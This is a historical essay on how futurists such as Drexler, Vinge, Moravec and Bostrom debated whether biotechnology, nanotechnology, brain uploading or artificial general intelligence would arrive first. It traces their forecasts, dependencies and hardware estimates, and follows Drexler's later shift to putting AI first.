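# Biotechnology, Nanotechnology or AI First: How Futurists Ordered the Technologies Leading to Artificial General Intelligence

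## The question and the technologies it compares

From the 1980s to the 2000s, a small circle of engineers, programmers, philosophers and science-fiction writers expected new technology to transform human life within decades, and argued over which technology would do so first. The main candidates were engineered biology, manufacturing with atomic precision, copying human brains into computers, and artificial intelligence at or above the human level. The order mattered to them because they expected the first to arrive to change how all the others developed. For example, a machine cleverer than any scientist could design a molecular factory, or a molecular factory could build the computers needed to run such a machine. *Nanotech and AI*, a Foresight Institute blog post from about 2009, called nanotechnology versus AI a "perennial question" that people had discussed at the institute's meetings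 for twenty years.

### The candidates

Biotechnology was the only candidate that already existed. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, defined it as the application of methods based on the biological sciences, which covers brewing and the manufacture of insulin. The futurists cared mostly about genetic engineering, the deliberate alteration of genes. Intelligence is partly genetic, so better control of genes might produce people more intelligent than any who had lived before, and those people would do the next round of research. The usual objection was that this would take too long. Bostrom noted that a biological discovery typically takes ten years to go from proof of concept to commercial success. Dan Clemmensen (1996), in *Paths to the Singularity*, an early essay comparing the routes, saw no way to quickly produce people with much greater mental capacity.

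The futurists had in mind molecular nanotechnology, which K. Eric Drexler proposed in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*: machinery that builds complex objects to an atomic design by controlling exactly where each chemical reaction happens. Its central device was the assembler, which Bostrom described as a construction machine too small to see under an ordinary microscope, with one or more robotic arms under computer control. An arm would hold a reactive molecule, bring it to a chosen spot on the workpiece, let it bond there, and go back for the next one. Living cells already contain something comparable, the ribosome, which builds proteins by joining amino acids in a specified sequence. The word "nanotechnology" now usually has a broader meaning. By 1987, according to the Foresight Institute's own history, a British trade journal was already using it for any product or device with dimensions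 or tolerances between 0.1 and 100 nanometres, and the US government later adopted a similarly broad definition.

An assembler that can build almost any stable structure can also build another assembler, and most of the expected consequences follow from this ability to self-copy. Mark Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, suggested that such systems might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. At that rate, one machine would become about a trillion after forty doublings, or ten hours, if it had enough raw material and energy. Enthusiasts hoped for very cheap goods, medical robots able to repair individual cells, and computers millions of times denser and faster than those of the 1990s. Rapid copying also raised fears of "grey goo", an accident in which self-copying machines run out of control and consume the living world, and of an arms race in which a country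 could multiply its weapons in days. Drexler and others later concluded that a desktop factory would be safer and work better than a swarm of free-roaming assemblers. Nobody has built either, and Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, acknowledged that this kind of manufacturing may not be feasible.

Uploading, also called whole brain emulation, means copying a particular brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. In a draft posted for comment, Bostrom (1998) described scanning the structure of the brain's synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, and then carrying out the same computations electronically. Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, described a gradual version in which tiny computers replace the neurons over time, so that the person never loses consciousness and no duplicate appears. They expected an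 uploaded mind to run hundreds or thousands of times faster than a biological one. A research team running at that speed could do a century's thinking in a few months, which would change the pace of other developments even if its members were no wiser than before.

The last candidate was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans do. Older texts call it "real AI", "strong AI" or "transhuman AI". An early use of the current phrase is in the paper Gubrud prepared for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over essentially any industrial or military task that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel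 credits his former employee Shane Legg with suggesting the phrase to him for a book published in 2005. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's use only some years later.

AGI stood out among the candidates because of an argument the British mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design a better machine than people could. That machine could design a still better one, and so on, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. An intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field is now called a superintelligence. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) proposed reaching it through a "seed AI", a program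 that starts out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself, using the intelligence gained from each redesign to make the next.

Anything that makes researchers more intelligent could start the loop in Good's argument, not only a machine, which is why the comparison included gene-edited humans and uploads. Clemmensen listed nanotechnology, genetic engineering, neural implants and AI as "threshold technologies", any one of which could bring about the rest. He added that onlookers might see them all arrive at once, because the new intelligence would develop the others immediately. On that view, the dispute is about which technology comes first, since the order of the rest hardly matters.

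### Three kinds of claim about order

People who argued about "what comes first" were often arguing about different things. A forecast claim is about what will happen, such as that nanotechnology will arrive before AI or that AI will arrive by 2030. A dependency claim is about whether one technology needs or speeds up another, such as that uploading needs scanning tools that only nanotechnology can supply. A preference claim is about what would be best, such as that AI should come before nanotechnology because the world would then be safer. Bostrom later turned preferences of this sort into a general policy, "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that they arrive in a safer order.

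Yudkowsky's plan shows how much the order someone predicts can differ from the order they want. He forecast nanotechnology for about 2010 and AI for 2020. But he also thought that nanotechnology would probably lead to a war capable of killing everyone, and that only a greater-than-human intelligence could reliably prevent it. He therefore wanted to change the order he had forecast, and proposed a project to build AI by 2010, or preferably by 2005.

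His dates also deliberately ignore dependencies between the technologies. He called them CRNS dates, for "Current Rate, No Singularity." Each is the year a technology would arrive if work continued at its present pace, with no help from the other technologies on the list, so it is not a plain prediction of when he expected the technology. His CRNS date for uploading was 2040. Hibbert and colleagues, by contrast, expected nanotechnology to supply both the computers for uploading and the instruments for examining a brain without destroying it. Anyone who accepts that dependency and a 2010 date for nanotechnology should expect uploading well before 2040.

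Gubrud and Yudkowsky both worried about an arms race built on self-copying factories, but they preferred nearly opposite orders. Gubrud thought that human-level AI would greatly speed the design of nanotechnology, and that assemblers could in turn build computers well beyond human capacity. He concluded that the worst cases were the two technologies arriving together, or nanotechnology arriving when the architecture and software for advanced AI were already in place. If assemblers came early, the world might have more time to get used to them. Their preferences differed largely because they expected different kinds of AI. Yudkowsky pictured a mind powerful enough to stop the war, while the AI in most of Gubrud's paper is something that rival states own, and that runs their mines, factories and armies without rest or dissent.

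### Vinge's list of routes

The essay that much of the later argument started from was by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. His own *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* puts his first printed piece on the subject in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Ten years later Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, gave the idea its best-known form. The Singularity, as he used the word, is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence together with the very rapid change that he expected to follow, beyond which existing models of the future stop working. He named four ways in which it might happen:

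- Someone develops computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first three depend largely on computer hardware, and Vinge based his date on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. He wrote that he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030," and he gave no separate date for biology.

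The date was uncertain, partly because specialists disagreed widely about how much computing a brain does. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge described, a minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally assume, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in about twenty years and a ten-billionfold gap in about sixty-six. Vinge conceded that if the gap was that large, the Singularity might never come, since hardware progress could stall first. He also expected the software to be difficult, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would probably appear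 only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

Vinge then separated AI from the network and interface routes, in which people stay part of the system. He called these routes intelligence amplification, or IA. Other writers have extended the term to any means of raising human intelligence, including genes, drugs and implants. Vinge thought IA was very likely a much easier road than pure AI because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. Building on a working mind should be simpler than understanding one and then constructing another from nothing. He suggested two modest projects, opening chess tournaments to teams of humans and computers and developing software to help groups think better than their individual members. He judged that the Internet was progressing fastest and that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else."

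Vinge had an opinion about which route was easiest, but did not settle which was safest. He had hoped that IA would also be the safer route, but admitted that he could not show it. Amplifying a few individuals might create a sinister elite. Humans also have a long evolutionary history of deadly competition, and Vinge thought that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one with that inheritance.

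Nanotechnology and uploading are missing from the list. Vinge knew Drexler's work well, but discussed it mainly to reject Drexler's hope of confining a superhuman machine and using its results safely. He returned to uploading in September 1998, in an email debate that included Hal Finney (1998) and the economist Robin Hanson. Vinge said he had not ruled uploading out, and he liked that it avoids most of the arguments that machine intelligence is impossible, because it copies a mind that already works. In its simplest form, though, it would yield only the same mind running faster, which he called "weak" superhumanity.

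### Where the argument took place

Three overlapping groups supplied most of the participants. The oldest was the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986, to coincide with the publication of *Engines of Creation*. Its purpose was to promote molecular nanotechnology and prepare for its dangers, and it held its first research conference in Palo Alto, California, in October 1989. AI was also a lasting interest, and the institute's history gives central place to both atomically precise manufacturing and AGI. In May 2000 it held a members' weekend titled "Confronting Singularity". One session, listed in the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), asked participants to assume that human-level AI would probably arrive in five to thirty years, by design or by accident, and to assess the risk of its running away.

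The Extropians were a looser group, formed around the magazine *Extropy*, which Max More and Tom Morrow started in 1988. The movement had an institute, conferences and an email list. Its members tended to be libertarian and optimistic about technology, with a strong interest in life extension, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival) and AI. They held that people could and should use technology to overcome human limits, a position that More named transhumanism. Much of the argument over the order of the technologies took place on the email list, and it was often disorganized. Hanson complained in 1998 that many people foresaw big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, so discussion broke up into lists of possibilities. Another member, John Clark, was untroubled by this. He wrote that AI was one path and nanotechnology another, and that "you only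 need one path to go somewhere."

The Singularity Institute came last, founded in July 2000 to build a seed AI. Yudkowsky had called for a nonprofit organisation of that name in his plan, which he also announced on the Extropians list, and the Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* names Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins alongside him. In May 2000, the first post on the Foresight Institute's news blog reported a new version of his technical paper on how to build a seed AI. In July, the Extropians had a thread titled "No nanotech before AI", in which Yudkowsky (2000) suggested that nanotechnology might not be entirely automated at first, and that anything more complicated than raw diamond might need a group of engineers to assemble it and watch for errors. He expected the first nanomaterials to cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram, with prices then falling about tenfold a year.

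## Drexler's Engines of Creation: from protein engineering to assemblers, with AI alongside

Most people in these debates took their picture of nanotechnology from Drexler, whose route to it began in biology. Engineers would learn to design proteins, use them as parts for simple molecular machines, and use those machines to build assemblers. The assemblers would then build computers far smaller and faster than any that chipmakers could produce. Drexler described the chemistry in a 1981 journal article. Five years later, in *Engines of Creation*, he added artificial intelligence, which develops alongside the molecular work rather than at a fixed point in the sequence. It speeds up that work and eventually runs on the resulting hardware.

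### From proteins to assemblers

In 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that people could approach the molecular scale from above, by having machines build successively smaller machines. *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) proposed starting with molecules instead. Conventional chipmaking handles atoms in bulk, so as parts shrink, the graininess of matter causes irregularities and defects. Living cells avoid this by building up from individual molecules. Biologists in 1981 could already synthesize a gene and get bacteria to make the protein it codes for, so anyone who could design a useful protein could hope to have bacteria produce it.

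Designing a new protein was the hard part. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and what it does depends on the shape it folds into, which chemists could not yet predict from the sequence of a natural protein. Drexler argued that designing a protein that folds predictably is a different problem from predicting how a natural one folds. Evolution does not favour proteins whose folding is easy to predict. Mutations that weaken a fold can accumulate, because natural selection weeds them out only once the protein barely holds together. Engineers, however, can pick their sequences. A chain of 1,000 amino acids, with twenty kinds to choose from at each position, has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences. If only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, there would still be 10⁶⁰⁰ that did, and designers could look for them by placing charged groups and chemical cross-links where they would stabilize the fold.

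By 1988 Drexler could point to alpha-4, a small protein that chemists had designed from scratch while the prediction problem was still unsolved. It took 22 kilocalories per mole to unfold, against 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of similar size. This supported the distinction between prediction and design, although alpha-4 was a simple bundle of four helices and far from being a machine part.

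To show that proteins could make up a machine, Drexler matched nearly all the parts of an ordinary factory with molecular counterparts. Collagen can serve as cable, the rotary motor that drives a bacterium's tail can turn a shaft, and the site where an enzyme binds its target can act as a clamp. Suitably shaped molecules assemble themselves in solution, so no machine is needed to put the parts together. The ribosome assembles itself this way from more than fifty different proteins. Drexler concluded that engineers could build a device that moves a molecule into position, forces it to react, and checks the result.

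These first machines would have the weaknesses of protein and work only in water at moderate temperatures. Drexler therefore wanted them mainly as tools for building a second generation of machines out of compact, strongly bonded solids. These could operate at low pressure or extreme temperatures and handle highly reactive molecules. He speculated that they could make most structures of any technological interest.

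In *Engines of Creation* these tougher machines became the assemblers. Freitas and Merkle (2004) report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that Drexler was lecturing widely about "replicating assemblers" by 1985. They also quote his argument that assemblers would be fast because an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm can move back and forth about fifty million times as quickly. He cautiously assumed only a million motions a second, each adding about one atom. He estimated that an assembler, with the computer and other machinery it needed to copy itself, would contain under 150 million atoms, and rounded this up to a billion to leave a margin. At a million atoms a second, a copy would take a thousand seconds, or a little over fifteen minutes, the copying time Gubrud later used. The assembler would also need a supply of chemicals and energy, and a molecular tape of instructions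 with a device to read it.

Biotechnology comes first in this order, but only as a source of tools. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a chapter from a popular book that Drexler co-wrote in 1991, describes molecular nanotechnology as "an alternative or a replacement" for biotechnology. Drexler's route does not include genetically engineered humans, the form of biotechnology that interested many other futurists.

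The last step was computing. In 1981 Drexler estimated that a cube a tenth of a micrometre on each side, containing about 100 million atoms, could store a bit or perform a logical operation while passing signals to its neighbours. A cubic centimetre holds 10¹⁵ such cubes. In the 1986 book he described a mechanical computer, with moving rods in place of wires, that would fit into a hundredth of a cubic micrometre. Mechanical signals travel about 100,000 times slower than electrical ones, but in a machine that small they would travel only a millionth as far, so the computer would still be faster than the electronic computers of the time. Electronic versions would be faster still.

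Drexler argued by analogy with what cells and chemists already do. He said a critic would have to claim that people will never design proteins, that proteins cannot form complex machines, or that protein machines cannot build tougher ones. He also rejected the objection that evolution would have produced such machines if they were useful, since the same reasoning would imply that wheels are useless and that nerves carry signals faster than wires. Some chemists, most prominently the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, rejected Drexler's idea. Even if every step of his argument is right, it shows only that such machines are possible, not how long they would take to develop. Drexler himself warned that it would be foolish to underestimate the time and effort required.

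### Technical AI and social AI

The 1981 article does not mention AI, although Drexler expected better computer simulations to help with protein design. He discussed AI in chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation* (reissued in 2006 with a new opening letter as *Engines of Creation 2.0*), where he divided it into two kinds. Technical AI deals with the physical world and leads towards automated engineering and scientific research. Social AI deals with human minds and leads towards machines that can pass the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in a written conversation.

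Drexler thought technical AI would have more effect on the pace of technology and might also be easier to build. A machine that passes the Turing test has to be intelligent and also imitate human knowledge and ways of thinking, while an automated engineer only has to produce designs that work. He could also point to a working example, EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that searched for useful designs and for better rules of thumb to guide its own search. In 1981 it helped Lenat win a national tournament of a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships, and it won again the next year after the organizers changed the rules. Lenat gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the first win. EURISKO also designed three-dimensional electronic circuits, which was closer to what Drexler had in mind.

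The language models of the 2020s do not fit this division, because they learned to hold a conversation and to write software from much the same training. But the division mattered to Drexler's argument about order, because it meant that AI could start to affect nanotechnology long before anyone built a machine with the full range of human abilities.

He described the effect as a loop. Better software for designing molecules helps engineers design protein machines and then assemblers. Assemblers build much faster computers, which run better design software, and that software produces better assemblers and computers. Good's intelligence explosion is a similar loop, but it needs a machine that surpasses every human to start, whereas Drexler's can start with ordinary design software under human direction. Each full cycle of Drexler's loop also includes building new hardware.

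Assemblers would also speed up the experiments that an automated engineer has to run. Engineers test so much partly because bulk materials are unpredictable. For example, metal fails when it does because of tiny cracks, which depend on details of how it was made. Parts built to an exact atomic design should match calculations much more closely. Where experiments were still necessary, assemblers could build microscopic apparatus in minutes and run a million tests at once.

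### The speed of an assembler-built brain

To estimate how fast AI might think, Drexler imagined hardware that copies the structure of the brain, with an electronic switch for each synapse and a wire for each nerve fibre. Synapses respond in thousandths of a second, and experimental electronic switches in 1986 were already about a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at under 100 metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. Signal speed is therefore the limit, so the machine should run about a million times faster than a brain.

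That figure assumes the machine is as large as a brain. Drexler calculated that the same structure, made from assembler-built parts, would fit into less than a cubic centimetre. A human brain has more than a thousand times that volume, so signals in the machine would have less than a tenth as far to travel. This raises the estimate to over ten million times. Because real synapses change as a person learns, Drexler gave each switch its own tiny computer and assembler, which would rebuild the switch in response to the signals passing through it.

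Heat was the main practical limit. Drexler assumed the brain used about 15 watts, so a version running a million times faster with the same efficiency would use 15 megawatts. He pictured a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, with three tons of water a minute flowing through its cooling channels. An engineer who works eight hours a day for a year puts in about 10.5 million seconds, so the machine would do a year's work in roughly ten seconds and centuries of work in an hour.

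The arithmetic holds up, but it covers only hardware. It shows how fast a machine that already thinks as well as a brain could run, not how to build one. Drexler's answer to that problem depends on nanotechnology. Molecular machines the size of viruses could examine a brain cell by cell, and engineers could then copy its pattern of connections without understanding how the brain as a whole produces thought. He considered this approach practically guaranteed to work. It closely resembles uploading, but Drexler used it here to show that AI was possible, not as a way for a particular person to survive.

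### What Drexler committed to

Drexler was confident that both assemblers and AI would arrive, but for different reasons. He thought that building assemblers through protein design was an engineering problem that needed no new science, and compared it to reaching the Moon by rocket, which competent engineers had known to be possible decades before the first satellite. He thought that writing a genuinely intelligent program would take new science, which put it "beyond firm projection." He was therefore surer of assemblers, but this comparison gives no date for either technology, and the more certain one could still take longer.

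Drexler gave a rough order for some of the stages. Computer-aided design would keep improving until automated engineering systems surpassed human engineers. These systems would help molecular technology mature in parallel. AI running on assembler-built hardware would then quickly bring many fields to the limits set by natural law. So he expected some technical AI before mature nanotechnology, and AI a million times faster than humans after it. He did not say whether an AI with general human abilities would come before or after the first assembler.

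*Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a much later blog post, says the 1986 book predicted assemblers within thirty years. Whatever Drexler's guess was, his argument doesn't produce a date. The Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, another chapter of the 1991 book, calls the timetable unpredictable and says that whether it takes ten years, fifty or a hundred depends on what people choose to work on. Drexler was less cautious in 1995, when he joined several other futurists in giving dates.

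Drexler was more definite about how suddenly the effects would come, because of what he called "design ahead," which means using known science to design things that nobody yet has the tools to build. If engineers can simulate molecular machines well, companies and governments have no reason to wait for the first assembler before designing what to make with it. Once it arrives, they could turn years of design work into hardware almost at once. Drexler thought that what people chose to design in advance might decide whether humanity survived, since the designs could be for weapons or for defences against them.

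Design ahead also makes the order of the technologies less clear-cut. The first assembler might appear when excellent design software and detailed plans for much faster computers already exist, and advanced AI could then follow very quickly. This scenario is close to one of the worst cases Gubrud described.

### Which steps need which

Some of the links Drexler draws between technologies are requirements, and others only speed up development. The firmest requirement is that the first assembler, a machine for placing molecules accurately, has to be built using something else that can already do this.

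That first tool does not have to be a protein. In 1981 Drexler claimed only that his route was sufficient, and he noted that chemists could use a different chain molecule if proteins proved too difficult. By 2006 he was proposing to combine proteins with frameworks of folded DNA, which researchers could design and make in a working day. Another approach uses no biological parts. *Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation* describes using the fine tip of a microscope to build structures from individual molecules on a flat surface. The surface lines the molecules up, which partly avoids the objection that mechanical "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to control a reaction. Biotechnology is therefore one possible route to nanotechnology, but nobody has shown that it is the only one.

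The book makes AI seem more dependent on assemblers than it is. Copying a brain may well require something like molecular machines to examine it, and building a computer that fits a mind into a cubic centimetre may require assemblers, but AI in general requires neither. In his 2006 letter, Drexler noted that conventional manufacturing had increased computer power 10,000-fold since the first edition, but that major advances in machine intelligence still required new ideas. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expressed a similar reservation in the book's foreword, writing that people could assemble trillions of tiny parts into intelligent machines, but only "once we learned how to do it." Much more capable AI was eventually built using ordinary chips, without assemblers.

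Drexler originally expected AI to speed up the development of nanotechnology. He thought human engineers could develop assemblers with ordinary design software, but would do it sooner with automated engineering. Nanotechnology does not physically require AI, but if a design problem is hard enough, people may be unable to finish it without a tool that speeds up the work. Drexler has since described AI's role in roughly those terms.

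### Drexler's later account

By 2006 Drexler had replaced his original self-copying assemblers with desktop factories. He calculated that a ten-kilogram factory could make ten kilograms of products in a few hours or less, including laptops with a billion processors, so he still expected computing to benefit. He suggested that such abilities might arrive sooner than most people expect.

He now puts AI first. In March 2024 he published a blog post titled *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, later revised as *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*. In it he describes forty years of disappointing progress in protein design, which ended when deep learning made it possible to predict and design protein structures. This fits the route he proposed in 1981, since designed proteins are still the first step. It fits less well with his argument that engineers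 could go ahead before scientists solved the prediction problem. Engineers did make some progress that way, but the large advances in design came together with those in prediction, and both came from AI.

Drexler still expects a long route from today's proteins to a molecular factory, with several more generations of materials and devices in between. He writes, "Design will again be the bottleneck, and AI will again set the pace." Others expect AI to get there very quickly. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who thinks that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two.

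He also considers nanotechnology less important to the overall outcome than he once did. The revised post opens with a note that readers can largely set the subject aside for now, and he writes that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary." He bases this on what he calls general implementation capacity, which he defines in *The Platform* as people's ability to achieve broad goals by designing, developing, deploying and adapting complex systems at scale. AI expands this capacity through automated research, robotics and better software. Molecular factories would expand it further, but in a similar direction.

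*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's summary of his recent work from around the start of 2026, mentions atomically precise manufacturing only in the notes, as a longer-term prospect. Drexler calls it "outside current credibility" but physically realistic, and cites a 2006 review by a US National Academies committee that he says endorsed the physical principles. The committee was more guarded about performance, concluding in a passage Drexler had quoted in his 2006 letter that properties such as error rates and speed of operation could be calculated in theory but "not predicted with confidence."

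Much of the 1986 loop remains, but assemblers are no longer essential to it. AI helps people develop better AI, and better ways of making and using everything else. Drexler sees no need for a machine that improves itself, and asks where the "self" in such a process would be. He expects that even superintelligent systems can work as collections of specialized tools on limited tasks, with people choosing among the plans they produce. This is recognizably the technical AI of his first book, but it no longer depends on nanotechnology for its hardware.

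## Moravec and Bostrom: AI from faster ordinary computers

Drexler expected assemblers to build the computers that would run the most powerful AI. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought ordinary chips would be enough. The price of computing had been falling for a century, and if it kept falling, a cheap computer would match the human brain in the 2020s. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) wrote that molecular and quantum computers would be important sooner or later, but that "humanlike robots are likely to arrive without their help." Bostrom made a similar case at almost the same time. If they were right, AI required only continued progress in the chip industry, not advances in biotechnology or nanotechnology. By Bostrom's figures, the industry already spent $20 to $30 billion a year on research and development.

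### Measuring the brain by the retina

Moravec came to the question while working on robot vision in the early 1970s. He was trying to give computers stereoscopic sight and found that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do it in real time. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI but that the field still needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy joked it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

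Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because it is a part of the brain that does something computers can also do. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. It processes roughly ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec multiplied 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

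This allows each of the brain's 100 billion neurons only 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, much as a vision program detects edges without imitating the cells of the eye.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or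 a hundredth would have been just as plausible, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

The step from the retina to the whole brain is also uncertain. In the 1980s Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³ operations a second. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than retinal ones. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is an unusual, highly optimized structure. He instead counted signals passing between small groups of neurons in the cortex, and got about 10¹⁶. Moravec replied that the retina might do either more or less computing than the average piece of brain the same size.

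### From computing power to a date

Moravec thought the biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power and would pass it within a decade. But he did not expect anyone to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when the computers running them cost about $1,000, so he based his predicted date on the price of computing. The computing power that a given sum could buy had doubled about every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months by the late 1990s. Ray Kurzweil later made growth curves of this kind much more widely known.

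A 100-MIPS workstation was too slow by a factor of a million. Closing that gap would take about twenty doublings, or twenty years at the fastest of those rates and thirty at the middle one, so Moravec expected suitable computers in the 2020s. His trend was fairly accurate for the first part of that period. Grace (2015), checking hardware prices for the research project AI Impacts, found that a billion floating-point operations a second cost about $3, compared with roughly $1 on Moravec's graph.

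Many engineers expected the trend to end much sooner, because parts of a chip can only get so small. Moravec answered that engineers had made the same prediction in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres. Research laboratories already had solutions, and companies developed them when the need arose. He expected existing techniques to last another decade, and components that exploit quantum effects to gradually replace them after that.

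Moravec also had to explain why AI had made so little progress while computers improved so much. He argued that AI researchers had not been getting the added computing power. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI budgets fell about as fast as the price of computing power, and researchers moved from machines costing millions of dollars to workstations costing $10,000. Throughout those thirty years, a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the available power doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and computers began to recognize speech and steer vehicles across the country.

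### Bostrom's range of estimates

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, outlined the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He finished the paper in 1997 and later added four postscripts. He used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the low estimate of the brain's computing power. For the high estimate, he assumed that every signal at every synapse counts. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and each synapse carries about 100 signals a second of perhaps 5 bits. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which Bostrom rounded to 10¹⁷. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to stand out from the background noise.

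He then applied Moore's law, the observation that the power of computer chips doubles at a regular rate. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Reaching 10¹⁴ would take an increase of 10¹⁴ ÷ (1.5 × 10¹²), or about 67 times. Since 2⁶ is 64, that is just over six doublings. If each takes 12 months, a supercomputer reaches the low estimate about six years later, at the start of 2004. If each takes 18 months, it gets there in just over nine years, at the start of 2007. The same calculation for both estimates gives dates slightly earlier than most of those Bostrom printed:

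| Estimate for the brain (operations a second) | Doublings needed | Date if each takes 12 months | Date if each takes 18 months | Bostrom's printed dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 and 2024 |

The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but this moves the date by only about ten to fifteen years, so both men could name a decade despite being very unsure of the brain's computing power. The calculation is more sensitive to whether the doubling continues. Bostrom did not trust Moore's law beyond about 2012, and both of his dates for the high estimate fall after that.

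These dates are also for the world's best supercomputers. Bostrom thought people working on general AI might have to wait up to another ten years for machines as powerful.

### Software from neuroscience

Bostrom doubted that programmers could write a mind by hand. The best-known attempt was Cyc, a huge database of facts and rules that a team had been typing in for over a decade. Bostrom preferred an artificial neural network that used principles borrowed from the brain and learned from experience as a child does. It would need a suitable initial structure, the right learning rules, of which he thought the brain might use only two or three, and sensory input, which cameras and microphones could already supply.

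Bostrom worried most about the brain's starting structure, because engineers would have a vast amount to copy if every human ability depended on its own complicated inborn wiring. But he thought the evidence suggested that most of the cortex starts out as a general-purpose learner. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use the visual part of the cortex to read Braille. If most of the cortex is a general-purpose learner, neuroscientists would have relatively little to discover before engineers could imitate it. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that they would know enough in fifteen years, by 2012.

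Bostrom's route to AI depended on neuroscience, but did not require a revolution in it. Engineers would need the brain's general principles rather than a map of any particular brain, so they could do without the molecular scanning machines that Drexler imagined. The original paper mentioned nanotechnology only in a note, as something to consider for computers in the longer term.

Bostrom was right that the successful approach would rely on learning, but he expected the learning method to come from understanding the cortex. He thought backpropagation, which adjusts a network's connections by working backwards from its errors, was biologically unrealistic and scaled poorly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers in the 2020s use it to train vastly larger networks, without having first worked out how the cortex learns.

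Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after AI reached the human level. Doubling the speed of the hardware a few times would produce a mind that thinks like a human but much faster, even if nobody improved the software. AIs could also copy skills directly from one another instead of each having to learn them from the beginning.

### How Bostrom revised the paper

In his first two postscripts, Bostrom reported that hardware was on or ahead of schedule. In October 1998 he noted that the US government had ordered a machine capable of 10¹³ operations a second for 2000. In August 2000 he added that IBM planned one above 10¹⁵ for around 2005. Much of the gain now came from linking more processors, so he proposed tracking progress by how much computing $100 million could buy rather than by the speed of a single processor.

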